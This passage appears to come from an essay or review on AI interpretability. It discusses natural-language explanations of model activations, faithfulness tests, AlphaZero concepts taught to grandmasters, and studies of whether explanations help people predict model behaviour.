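FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and a score of 0 means the paragraphs were no more useful than the mean. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries of text, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

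One of their cases is a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The explanation already mentioned a rabbit before Claude Opus 4.6 began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They then rebuilt an activation from each of the original and edited versions, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. This worked about half the time, with the second line usually ending in "mouse" or "house". The explanation therefore contained something that affects the rhyme, but it also included a line of verse that was not in the prompt.

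Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such inventions. For example, an explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. The researchers could check all of these claims against the text, but people mostly want to know what the model is planning or suspects, and there is no text to check those explanations against.

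Without such a check, it can be hard to call an explanation false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers an explanation stating that a baking recipe was about dogs. The researchers called it implausible but not false, because they couldn't rule out that it truly described the model's computation.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they use indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. For explanations written in sentences, the tests to compare are rebuilding and intervention.

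Šekrst and Geld argue that rebuilding an activation from its explanation tests the wrong thing. They imagine an explanation which claims that a certain state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the second copy of the model can rebuild it just as well when someone deletes the second claim or replaces it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Even when the second claim does affect the rebuilding, it counts in the explanation's favor because it brings the result closer to the activation, not because it is true.

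The argument uses an idealised example, and nobody seems to have tested statements about a model's purposes in this way. But it fits two noisy trends that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they deleted individual claims about the text. On average, deleting true claims harmed the rebuilding more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims that were close to the topic also did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones, as one would expect if claims get credit for being close to the topic.

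Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" is a better test because it is an intervention. Šekrst and Geld accept this but add that such an experiment may show less than its description suggests. In another autoencoder experiment, the researchers edited an explanation to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's choices changed. This shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency towards certain answers. The rabbit case is less open to this doubt, since "planning to end with 'rabbit'" may mean little more than being in a state that leads to that ending.

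A false explanation can leave a reader worse off, like the baseball visitor who thinks the walk to first base is a reward. If the two-path account is correct, a reader of the model's own explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 will be confidently wrong about the effect of replacing 6 + 9 with 1 + 2, even though the explanation was clear and she followed every step.

### Choosing between explanations

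Two explanations can pass the same tests and still contradict each other. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two research teams that studied the same task and proposed apparently valid but incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers need agreed standards for choosing between such explanations, and they take these standards from the philosophy of science.

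Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a valid explanation of this kind must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. The carrying account makes such predictions, but if the graph is right, it refers to a step that doesn't exist in the network. Among valid explanations, they prefer those that compress the observations, an idea they take from Wilkenfeld, and those that predict new observations.

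They give formulas for several of these virtues. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data and k(E) measures how complex E is. Suppose researchers made the 1 + 2 replacement and the model answered 93. A defender of the carrying account could add "except when somebody changes a feature, and then the tens stay as they were". If this raises the probability of the data by more than it costs in complexity, the original account was easy to vary.

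Another formula measures how well an explanation connects several observations, over and above predicting each one:

CoEx(E) = log [ P(all the data | E) / the product of P(each item | E) ].

Suppose that, according to some explanation, damaging the 6 + 9 feature has an even chance of spoiling both the model's sums and its citations, and otherwise spoils neither. The probability that both go wrong is then 1/2, whereas it would be 1/4 if the two failures were independent. If both do go wrong, the explanation scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit for connecting them, because 1/2 is twice 1/4. The account of the 6 + 9 feature connects different results in this way to some extent, since it covers sums, citations and a table of astronomical observations, in which the model has to predict that a period beginning at minute 6 will end at minute 45.

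The formulas are precise, but researchers still have to decide how to measure complexity and what counts as a single observation. Lindsey and colleagues trust case studies more, and compare their method to a microscope, which is valuable because of the discoveries people make with it. This is a reasonable way to choose a method, but a useful method can still produce a false explanation in a particular case.

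Disputes like these are the best argument that interpretability needs philosophy. Chalmers thinks philosophers can help provide its foundations. Engineers can measure precisely how well an activation can be reconstructed from a paragraph, but more such measurements won't show whether reconstruction is a test of the paragraph's truth. To answer that, someone has to distinguish identifying a state from describing what it does.

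Andrés Páez proposed in 2019 that research on explainable AI should take a pragmatic turn and study what helps people understand and use a system. Šekrst and Geld discuss the pragmatist view that what counts as an explanation depends on the inquirer's interests, and reply that their objection holds whatever those interests are. An auditor may care only whether a model has a hidden goal, but a paragraph describing a goal the model doesn't have won't help her. As with van Fraassen's why-questions, her interests determine which question she asks, but the answer still has to be true.

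Usefulness and truth can also conflict in a milder way, because an explanation that people can follow has to leave things out. Will Fleisher has defended simplified explanations of AI systems by comparing them to idealisations in science. Physicists can learn about real gases from a model in which the molecules take up no space, because their size makes little difference to many of the questions physicists ask. Whether a simplification is acceptable therefore depends on what the reader wants to explain.

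Both accounts of 36 + 59 are simplifications. "Take the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92" leaves out the error nodes, the attention patterns and thousands of minor features. If the graph is right, this account is still accurate enough for a reader who wants to know what happens when somebody changes the last digit. The carrying account is just as short and much more familiar, but it is wrong about how the last digit affects the tens, which the reader needs to know to answer 93.

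## Teaching people a model's concepts by example

A label such as "deadlines" can describe a feature only in words that people already have. If a model uses a pattern that doesn't match any human concept, no phrase will describe it well. Researchers could instead show people examples of the pattern and let them work out what the examples have in common.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them by example to four of the world's best players. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and now plays far better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search procedure uses the network to explore possible lines of play. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge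 in AlphaZero*, had found that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game.

### Finding a concept that nobody has named

When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network produces a list of activations, *z*. In one of the layers the researchers used, the list has 16,384 numbers. They assume that a concept corresponds to another list of the same length, the concept vector *v*. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply each activation by the matching entry of *v* and add up the results to get *v·z*.

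For a familiar concept, such as control of the centre, people could sort positions into those that show it and those that don't, and then look for a vector that separates the two groups. Nobody can do this for an unknown concept. Schut and colleagues therefore used AlphaZero's own choices. In any position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. If AlphaZero chose the line because it brings about some concept, the concept's vector should give the chosen line a higher total than a rejected line at every step *t*:

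*v·z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v·z*⁻ₜ

Here *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ for those after *t* moves of the rejected one. The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates almost equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

Many vectors can meet these conditions. The researchers take the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs, because this usually makes most of the entries zero. In an invented example, a layer has only three activations. The chosen line gives (2, 5, 1) after one move and (3, 6, 1) after two, while the rejected line gives (2, 3, 2) and (4, 4, 1). A vector of zeros would meet the inequality, so suppose also that the chosen line has to score at least 1 more than the rejected line at each step. The vector (−1, 0, −1) does this,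 giving the chosen line −3 and the rejected line −4 after one move, then −4 and −5 after two. The vector (0, 0.5, 0) also does, with 2.5 and 1.5, then 3 and 2. The sizes of the two vectors are 2 and 0.5, so the method picks the second.

In this example, the concept is whatever the middle activation responds to. The method has found something that distinguishes good lines from bad ones, without showing what that something is. It may miss concepts that no single vector can represent, and it looks for one concept behind each plan when there may be several.

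### Keeping the concepts that are new and teachable

To find advanced ideas, the researchers looked at positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale of chess strength, which means it should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one.

They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than a fifth of the positions that showed the concept. They trained it to imitate the teacher on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The student learned more from the concept's positions and afterwards did better even on random ones, so part of what it learned was probably not specific to the concept. This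 stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basic patterns from each group of games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector separately from each set, using equal numbers of patterns. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

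"New" therefore means that an idea fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits human games. A grandmaster might know the idea but avoid it because it is too risky to play with little time on the clock. The novelty test can't distinguish avoiding an idea from not knowing it.

Finally, the researchers looked for positions where the concept vector gave AlphaZero's chosen line the higher total. They used these positions as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

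Two of the puzzles for one concept show how hard it can be to say what such positions share. In the first, a grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero plays it to g5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and it retreats to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker. White can then give up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it isn't. In the second puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king.

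The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit many good chess moves. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They also drew a graph linking the concept to ones that people have named, and found a connection with gaining space. This gives a reader some idea of the concept, but not enough to find the bishop's detour.

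### Four grandmasters and about a hundred puzzles

All four players were current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and no two players had the same set of concepts. They first tried to solve the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

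| Player | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards (new puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). The preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the fourth player's later score as 44 per cent, which fits 7 of 16. On either count, the player solved one more puzzle than before.

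Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The usual formula gives about 0.32 even if both falls were of one puzzle and the gains were spread as evenly as possible. The average gain would then be about 2.7 standard errors, which is still significant at the 5 per cent level in a simple test but much less secure than the published figures suggest.

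The scores are also a rough measure of what the players saw in a position. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues counted a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong, which is stricter than most puzzle tests. But players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, and they got no more credit than players who never thought of it. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and although the researchers divided them between the two tests at random, there were only four per concept, so one easy puzzle can make a large difference.

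The study's biggest weakness is that it reports no comparison group of players who took both tests without studying the concepts in between. Schut and colleagues recognise that the lessons may simply have prompted players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. They think top players are less open to this, since they look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but a comparison like the one they ran for the student network would have been informative here. Another group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines in random positions before taking the second test, though they would have been hard to find because so few players are this strong.

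### What the players may have learned

If the improvement is real, the players gained an ability. They solved positions they hadn't seen before, as the most demanding items on Hills's list require. The player who studied the concept with the bishop's detour went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

It is less clear whether the players came to understand AlphaZero or just chess. The second test resembles a simulation test, because a player scores by choosing the move AlphaZero would choose. But AlphaZero's move is usually the best one, so a player who had learned nothing about AlphaZero could score just as well by playing better chess. Ordinary sums had the same problem as a test of whether someone understands how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. To tell whether players understand AlphaZero itself, researchers would need to ask them to predict its mistakes.

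The players' written comments suggest that they formed at least some propositions for themselves. After seeing AlphaZero's lines for the second puzzle, one player wrote that the queen move stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4, and puts the queen on a better square if White later pushes the b-pawn. Another strong player could learn all of this by reading the comment. But the player was describing one position, and didn't say what it has in common with the one where the bishop takes a detour.

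The players may also have changed what they paid attention to. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn early which ideas belong in which kinds of position. When White's queen and rooks are near a weakened king, for example, most players attack it. In one such position, AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers think AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. A player who learned to do the same would have acquired something like a perspective in Camp's sense. This would also fit the cases where players mentioned AlphaZero's move but rejected it because they gave too little weight to the reasons for it.

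Even so, a coach could put some of this into words, such as "Spend longer on quiet moves that seem too slow." Suppose researchers gave one group of players only this advice and another group AlphaZero's lines. If both improved equally, the examples would have conveyed nothing beyond the advice. If the second group improved more, players could then write down how they understood each concept, and researchers could test whether other players learned as much from those descriptions. Schut and colleagues avoided descriptions because words tend to make a new concept sound like an old one. Their results suggest that examples can teach without words, but don't show that words would have failed.

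### Why the study needed grandmasters

Schut and colleagues chose the strongest players they could find because they were looking for ideas beyond current human knowledge. They refer to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. They hoped AlphaZero's concepts would fall in this zone for world champions.

A beginner's results would also have been hard to interpret. She would need to learn why a pawn on h6 weakens the king before she could understand the bishop's detour. If her scores then rose, she might only have learned ordinary chess concepts. A grandmaster already knows nearly all of these, so an improvement is more likely to come from learning the new one.

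Grandmasters also make up for the lack of explanation. A chess position has many properties, and the players had to work out for themselves which ones mattered. They have long practice at this, because coaches often teach a theme by setting puzzles on it. Even so, one of them called the positions "very complicated". The researchers expect that other people might need a different kind of teaching, so the results are little evidence of whether examples alone would help someone with less background.

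### Choosing examples that are easier to read

Better examples might reduce how much the learner has to supply. In *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, Mann (2024) applies Elgin's theory of exemplification to image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as "robin". She asks which examples help people understand why a classifier puts certain pictures in a class. She thinks this understanding involves being able to judge whether a new picture also belongs in that class.

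Mann compares two ways of learning to recognise a bird. A photograph may show an atypical bird, half hidden among others. The drawing in a field guide shows a typical one, leaves out the clutter and may add small arrows pointing to the important markings. She calls examples like the photograph "samples" and examples like the drawing "exemplars", a word Elgin uses for anything that exemplifies. Samples and exemplars differ only in how much they do to prevent misreading, which is a matter of degree.

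By this standard, she finds most existing methods wanting:

- Some methods show several typical pictures from a class. A viewer who sees ten robins will probably assume that the red breast matters, when the classifier may be responding to a watermark or the background.
- Others colour the parts of one picture that most affected its classification. This narrows down where to look, but a coloured patch on the breast could mean its shape or its colour. These methods can't show the effect of overall brightness or contrast, and most of them say little about other pictures.
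- A third approach, feature visualization, generates an artificial picture that the classifier scores as highly as possible for "robin". The result may be a surreal jumble of distorted birds. If researchers force it to look more natural, irrelevant details creep back in.

Mann thinks feature visualization comes closest to producing exemplars. She accepts that even several exemplars may not be enough for a class as varied as "animal". She also warns that some could hurt people, such as a picture showing the features that led a Google app to label photographs of Black people as gorillas.

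Her comparison with field guides has another problem. An artist who draws a robin already knows which markings distinguish it, but researchers usually don't know which features a classifier uses, so they may emphasise the wrong ones when they tidy up an example. If the classifier relies on the watermark, a clear picture of a red breast would mislead viewers more than ten cluttered photographs, because it would leave the watermark out. Researchers should therefore test an exemplar as they would test a label, for instance by removing the red breast from new pictures and checking whether the classification changes.

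Mann describes visual explanations as non-propositional because they are pictures. But as with the orrery, a viewer may still learn a proposition from one, such as that the classifier relies on a reddish breast. Mann herself assumes that the understanding she has in mind requires an explanation that specifies how the class depends on features of the image.

The chess puzzles were real positions full of irrelevant detail, so most of them were closer to samples than to exemplars in her sense. But the players tried each puzzle before they saw AlphaZero's line, so they could compare that line with their own. Mann notes that relevant contrasts make examples easier to interpret. The contrast is nearly ideal in the puzzle with the bishop's detour, because the bishop ends up on e3 in both plans and the main difference is the pawn on h6.

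### Words for concepts that people don't have

Another solution is to name the new concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts and so need new words in common. Some would stand for human concepts that people want to teach machines, and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. A new word should be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

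The chess research gives their premise some support. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* examined a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Tests could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. The lower accuracy could mean either that the deeper layers use concepts people lack or that they represent familiar ones in a form the tests couldn't read.

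Hewitt and colleagues introduced a new word that controls the length of a language model's answers, and another that makes its answers more varied. Both are useful, but people already understand length and variety, so the demonstration shows only that a model can learn words for human concepts. Anyone who wants to understand the model has the harder task of learning words for concepts that only the model has, and the demonstration doesn't show that people can do this.

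English-speaking chess players borrowed the word "zugzwang" from German for a position in which a player would be fine if she could pass, but any move she makes will damage her position. One sentence is enough to define it, although most beginners also need to see a few examples. Researchers could teach AlphaZero's concepts the same way if those concepts had similar definitions. Otherwise, players could learn a new word for a concept only from examples, which is how the grandmasters learned the concepts without having words for them.

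The word would still be useful. Two players who had learned it could tell each other that a position was another case of the same thing, which they previously had no short way to say. Researchers could also ask each player to pick out more cases, then compare the players' choices with each other and with the concept vector. If the players agreed with each other but not with the vector, they would have learned a shared concept that wasn't AlphaZero's.

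## What developers learn from explanations of their models

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves may simply have become better at chess, but a developer who wants to debug or repair a model has to learn about the model itself, including the mistakes it makes. Researchers usually test whether an explanation helps with this by asking people to predict what the model will do.

### Simulation tests

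In a simulation test, people study some of a model's inputs and outputs and then predict its outputs on inputs they haven't seen. The score of an explanation E is the difference it makes to their accuracy:

S(E) = A(with E) − A(without E),

where A is the percentage of outputs they predict correctly. If people get 60 per cent right without the explanation and 75 per cent with it, the score is 15 points. This is the cognitive gain from E, with correct predictions standing in for understanding. Without the subtraction, the explanation would get credit for what people already knew. Anybody can predict that a decent spam filter will block an advertisement for cheap pills.

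Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call this forward simulation. They also used a variant, counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict what the model will do when part of the input changes. Participants are therefore answering one of Woodward's what-if questions about the model. For example, a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Participants had to predict whether the model would still call the review positive when "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human".

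Such tests are unreliable if an explanation gives away the model's output, and some explanations include the model's predicted probability. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) mentions an experiment by Treviso and Martins in which some kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's output even when they saw nothing else. In forward simulation, Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on inputs that no explanation had covered. To avoid the problem raised by ordinary sums and chess puzzles, they also chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. A person who ignored the model and always gave the correct answer would then score 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

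A good score at predicting a model's outputs is evidence of understanding but doesn't prove it. Someone who scores well has found a rule that agrees with the model on the test inputs, but the model may work differently. Suppose a classifier labels a dog "wolf" whenever there is snow in the picture. A developer who has worked this out will predict its labels well, but she may not know whether it responds to the whiteness of the snow or to its texture. To find out, she would need to see how it labels a dog on something white that lacks the texture of snow, such as a white sofa. A bad score doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, because a person may understand the principle a model works on but be unable to do the arithmetic in her head.

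### Tests on reviews, incomes and animals

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of the film-review model and of another model that used census data to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first made predictions after seeing examples without explanations, and then again with explanations from one of five methods.

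Two results were statistically significant. LIME approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum and shows the few items with the most weight. It raised accuracy on the census data by 11.3 points from an average of about 71 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. The second method uses a model that classifies each new case by its similarity to stored examples, and shows people the most similar one. This method raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. The other results ranged from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 7.4.

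These results are weak evidence for either method. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, so about one would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold even if no explanation had any effect. The evidence against the other methods is also weak, because each combination of method and data had only about four student tests. The students also saw the same examples and questions twice, always with the explanations the second time, so practice could account for some of any improvement.

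The review about the "bittersweet film" suggests why explanations sometimes fail. The model switched to "negative" on the changed version, but only 7 of 13 answers were right after people saw the explanations. One method's explanation of the original verdict amounted to a rule that reviews like this one containing "bittersweet" are nearly always positive. That may be true, but the rule doesn't cover reviews without the word. LIME gave every word a tiny weight, which suggested that no change would matter much. Readers could have understood both explanations perfectly and still had no way to tell how the model would label the changed review.

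Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test with image classifiers. They recruited 1,150 people online and, after removing careless participants, kept about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's verdicts, then predicted its verdicts on seven new ones. Some saw only the pictures and verdicts. Others also saw maps from one of six attribution methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the verdict. To check whether any map would help simply by making people pay more attention, a further group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching areas and were made without using the classifier. The new pictures came without maps. Each person was in only one group, so no one could carry over practice from another.

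In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused two species of fox. The table shows the average accuracy over the three rounds without maps, and how much it changed with three of the methods and with the uninformative maps. These values are calculated from the published figures.

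| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map (per cent correct) | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Grad-CAM | +20.9 | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4 | +9.8 | −4.4 |
| Saliency | +4.0 | +9.6 | +0.1 |
| Uninformative map | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |

Grad-CAM was the most helpful method for huskies and wolves, but its gain on the leaves wasn't statistically significant. For Saliency it was the other way round. No method helped with the foxes.

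Colin and colleagues divide the two accuracies instead of subtracting them, which can change how explanations rank. An explanation that raises people's accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent scores 75/60 = 1.25, and one that raises it from 80 to 95 per cent scores 95/80 ≈ 1.19. Both add 15 percentage points, but the first ranks higher, even though it removes only 15 of every 40 errors and the second removes 15 of every 20.

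Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. Mann made the same complaint about coloured patches. A bright patch over the ears doesn't help much if both species have similar ears. Colin and colleagues found some support for this, since the maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. But they compared only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

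Their finding about faithfulness matters more to developers who have to choose a method. Researchers commonly measure how faithful a map is by deleting the highlighted pixels and seeing how far the classifier's confidence falls. Maps that did well on this measure didn't help people more, and may have helped them slightly less. An explanation can evidently be accurate in this sense without being useful to its readers.

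### The illusion of explanatory depth

People's ratings of an explanation may be a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate how much explanations helped them, on a scale from 1 to 7. They found no evidence that people who rated an explanation of a film review 5 instead of 4 predicted the model any better. The estimated difference in accuracy was between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. Explanations that combined several methods got some of the best ratings without clearly improving anyone's predictions.

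People are also poor judges of their understanding of everyday things. In the study described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

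*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises the causes Rozenblit and Keil proposed for the illusion. One is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to think they know how the parts work together. Another is that people can easily tell whether they remember a fact, such as the capital of Austria, but have no clear sign of when an explanation is complete. A list of labelled features could mislead readers in both ways, because they learn many names and can't tell what is missing. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they already know things they could easily look up with a search engine or an AI.

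Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people reading explanations of a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. The participants, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, saw a table of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked values that had raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked values that had lowered it. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

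| Stage | Online (107 people) | Supervised by video (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | (no rating) |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, the online group answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the supervised group 2.85, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only in the supervised group, who also spent longer on it. The online group stayed confident until they saw their results.

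This is good evidence that people overestimated how well they understood the model, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused this. The online group rated their understanding above the middle of the scale before they saw any explanation, and the explanations raised the rating by only 0.42. Nobody took the prediction test without explanations, so the study can't show how much people learned from them. Some other explanations don't raise confidence even this much. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* cites a study by Chu, Roy and Andreas in which explanations of a model that guessed people's ages didn't affect how much people trusted it.

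The coloured cells could also mislead a careful reader. They showed Shapley values, which give each input a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 points from the average of 32 per cent. Suppose a simpler model predicts a risk of 50 per cent for people who have both a low income and a missed payment, and 10 per cent for everyone else. To explain a prediction of 50 per cent, we start from a person with neither and add the two facts one at a time. Adding low income first changes nothing, but adding it after the missed payment raises the predicted risk by 40 points. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 20 points, and the missed payment also gets 20.

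Without the missed payment, the risk would be 10 per cent, but a reader who sees these two numbers will probably expect it to be 30. The numbers are correct, but they don't show that the two facts matter only in combination. To avoid the mistake, she has to know how the method calculates the numbers.

### Data scientists who misread their plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with one of two common interpretability tools. One calculates Shapley values. The other builds a simpler kind of model that adds up a separate effect for each input, so a graph of each effect shows exactly what the model does with that input.

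The researchers had tampered with the census data used to build the models. For 10 per cent of the people who earned more than $50,000, they replaced the person's age with the average, 38, which is how programmers sometimes fill in missing values. The models learned to associate being 38 with high earnings, and the plots showed a spike at that age. Only 4 of the 11 data scientists found the spike suspicious, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion or a need for more tests. The researchers had also given the same employer several names, entered education twice and put working hours into arbitrary bands. Across the four faults, the data scientists noticed 11 out of a possible 44. They did better when asked whether a model built on data from 1994 would suit the present day, which 10 of them doubted. They rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of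 7.

One data scientist said of the spike at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot correctly showed that the model treated 38-year-olds differently, but the data scientist mistook this for a discovery about incomes. Another ran a statistical test on the data and was satisfied when it agreed with the plot about age. The test was bound to agree because it used the same faulty data as the model. These data scientists didn't suspect that the data might be wrong, and nothing in the plot could have led them to suspect it.

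Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident in the models than the others, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and no more likely to mention suspicions about the data, the models or the tools. Across both groups, about two-thirds thought the model was ready for use. Some people invented reasons for what they saw, such as that widowed people earn more because they inherit. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, even with a tutorial available.

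The study shows that trained people can misread correct explanations and accept scrambled ones. In the survey, participants who used the simpler additive models read their plots more accurately than those who used Shapley values, so some of the difficulty came from the tool. The study had no group without a tool, so it doesn't show whether the plots helped or harmed.

Training in AI still seems to make some difference. Kaur and colleagues report that the more experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model on the basis of nonsensical plots. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports a hint, from qualitative analysis of a case study, that people with technical knowledge of computing differ from others in how confident they feel about explanations and how understandable they find them. It proposes giving the same explanation to engineers and to passengers of self-driving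 cars. That would be worth doing, but only a simulation test would measure what people learn from an explanation rather than how confident they feel about it. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for their participants' expertise, and that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert, as the expertise reversal effect would suggest.

Experience in AI also doesn't guarantee that someone will understand a particular explanation. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who tried a new tool. Most used it successfully to answer questions, despite struggling with background concepts such as how common each class is before one looks at any evidence. The study concludes that even experienced people need good tutorials.

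### Makers and readers of explanations

These experiments are several years old. They tested methods that score words, table columns or parts of pictures, mostly on small models that choose between two answers, and many participants had only a few minutes to learn. If a map didn't help strangers predict a fox classifier, that is little evidence that an attribution graph won't help an engineer who studies it for a week. A language model's output is also harder to predict than "fox A" or "fox B", so an examiner would have to ask about something coarser, such as whether the model will refuse a request. The findings about readers are more likely to apply to newer explanations, since someone who accepts a spike on a graph because it looks authoritative may accept a fluent paragraph about a model's plans even more easily.

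Recent work on language models has mostly tested explanations on the people who produced them. Gurnee and colleagues predicted how swapping "spider" for "ant" would change a model's answer about legs, and Lindsey and colleagues predicted the effect of replacing Texas with California. These experiments resemble counterfactual simulation tests, except that they change the model's activations instead of its input. They are demanding in one way, because knowing the correct answer to the original question doesn't help predict the result.

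However, they measure the explanation's accuracy more than anyone's understanding of the model. Once the researchers had identified the patterns, anyone who knows that ants have six legs could have predicted "6". There is also no baseline, because nobody tried to predict the same interventions without the explanation. To find out what developers gain, researchers could give some engineers a graph and others only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs, then ask both groups to predict the effects of interventions they hadn't seen.

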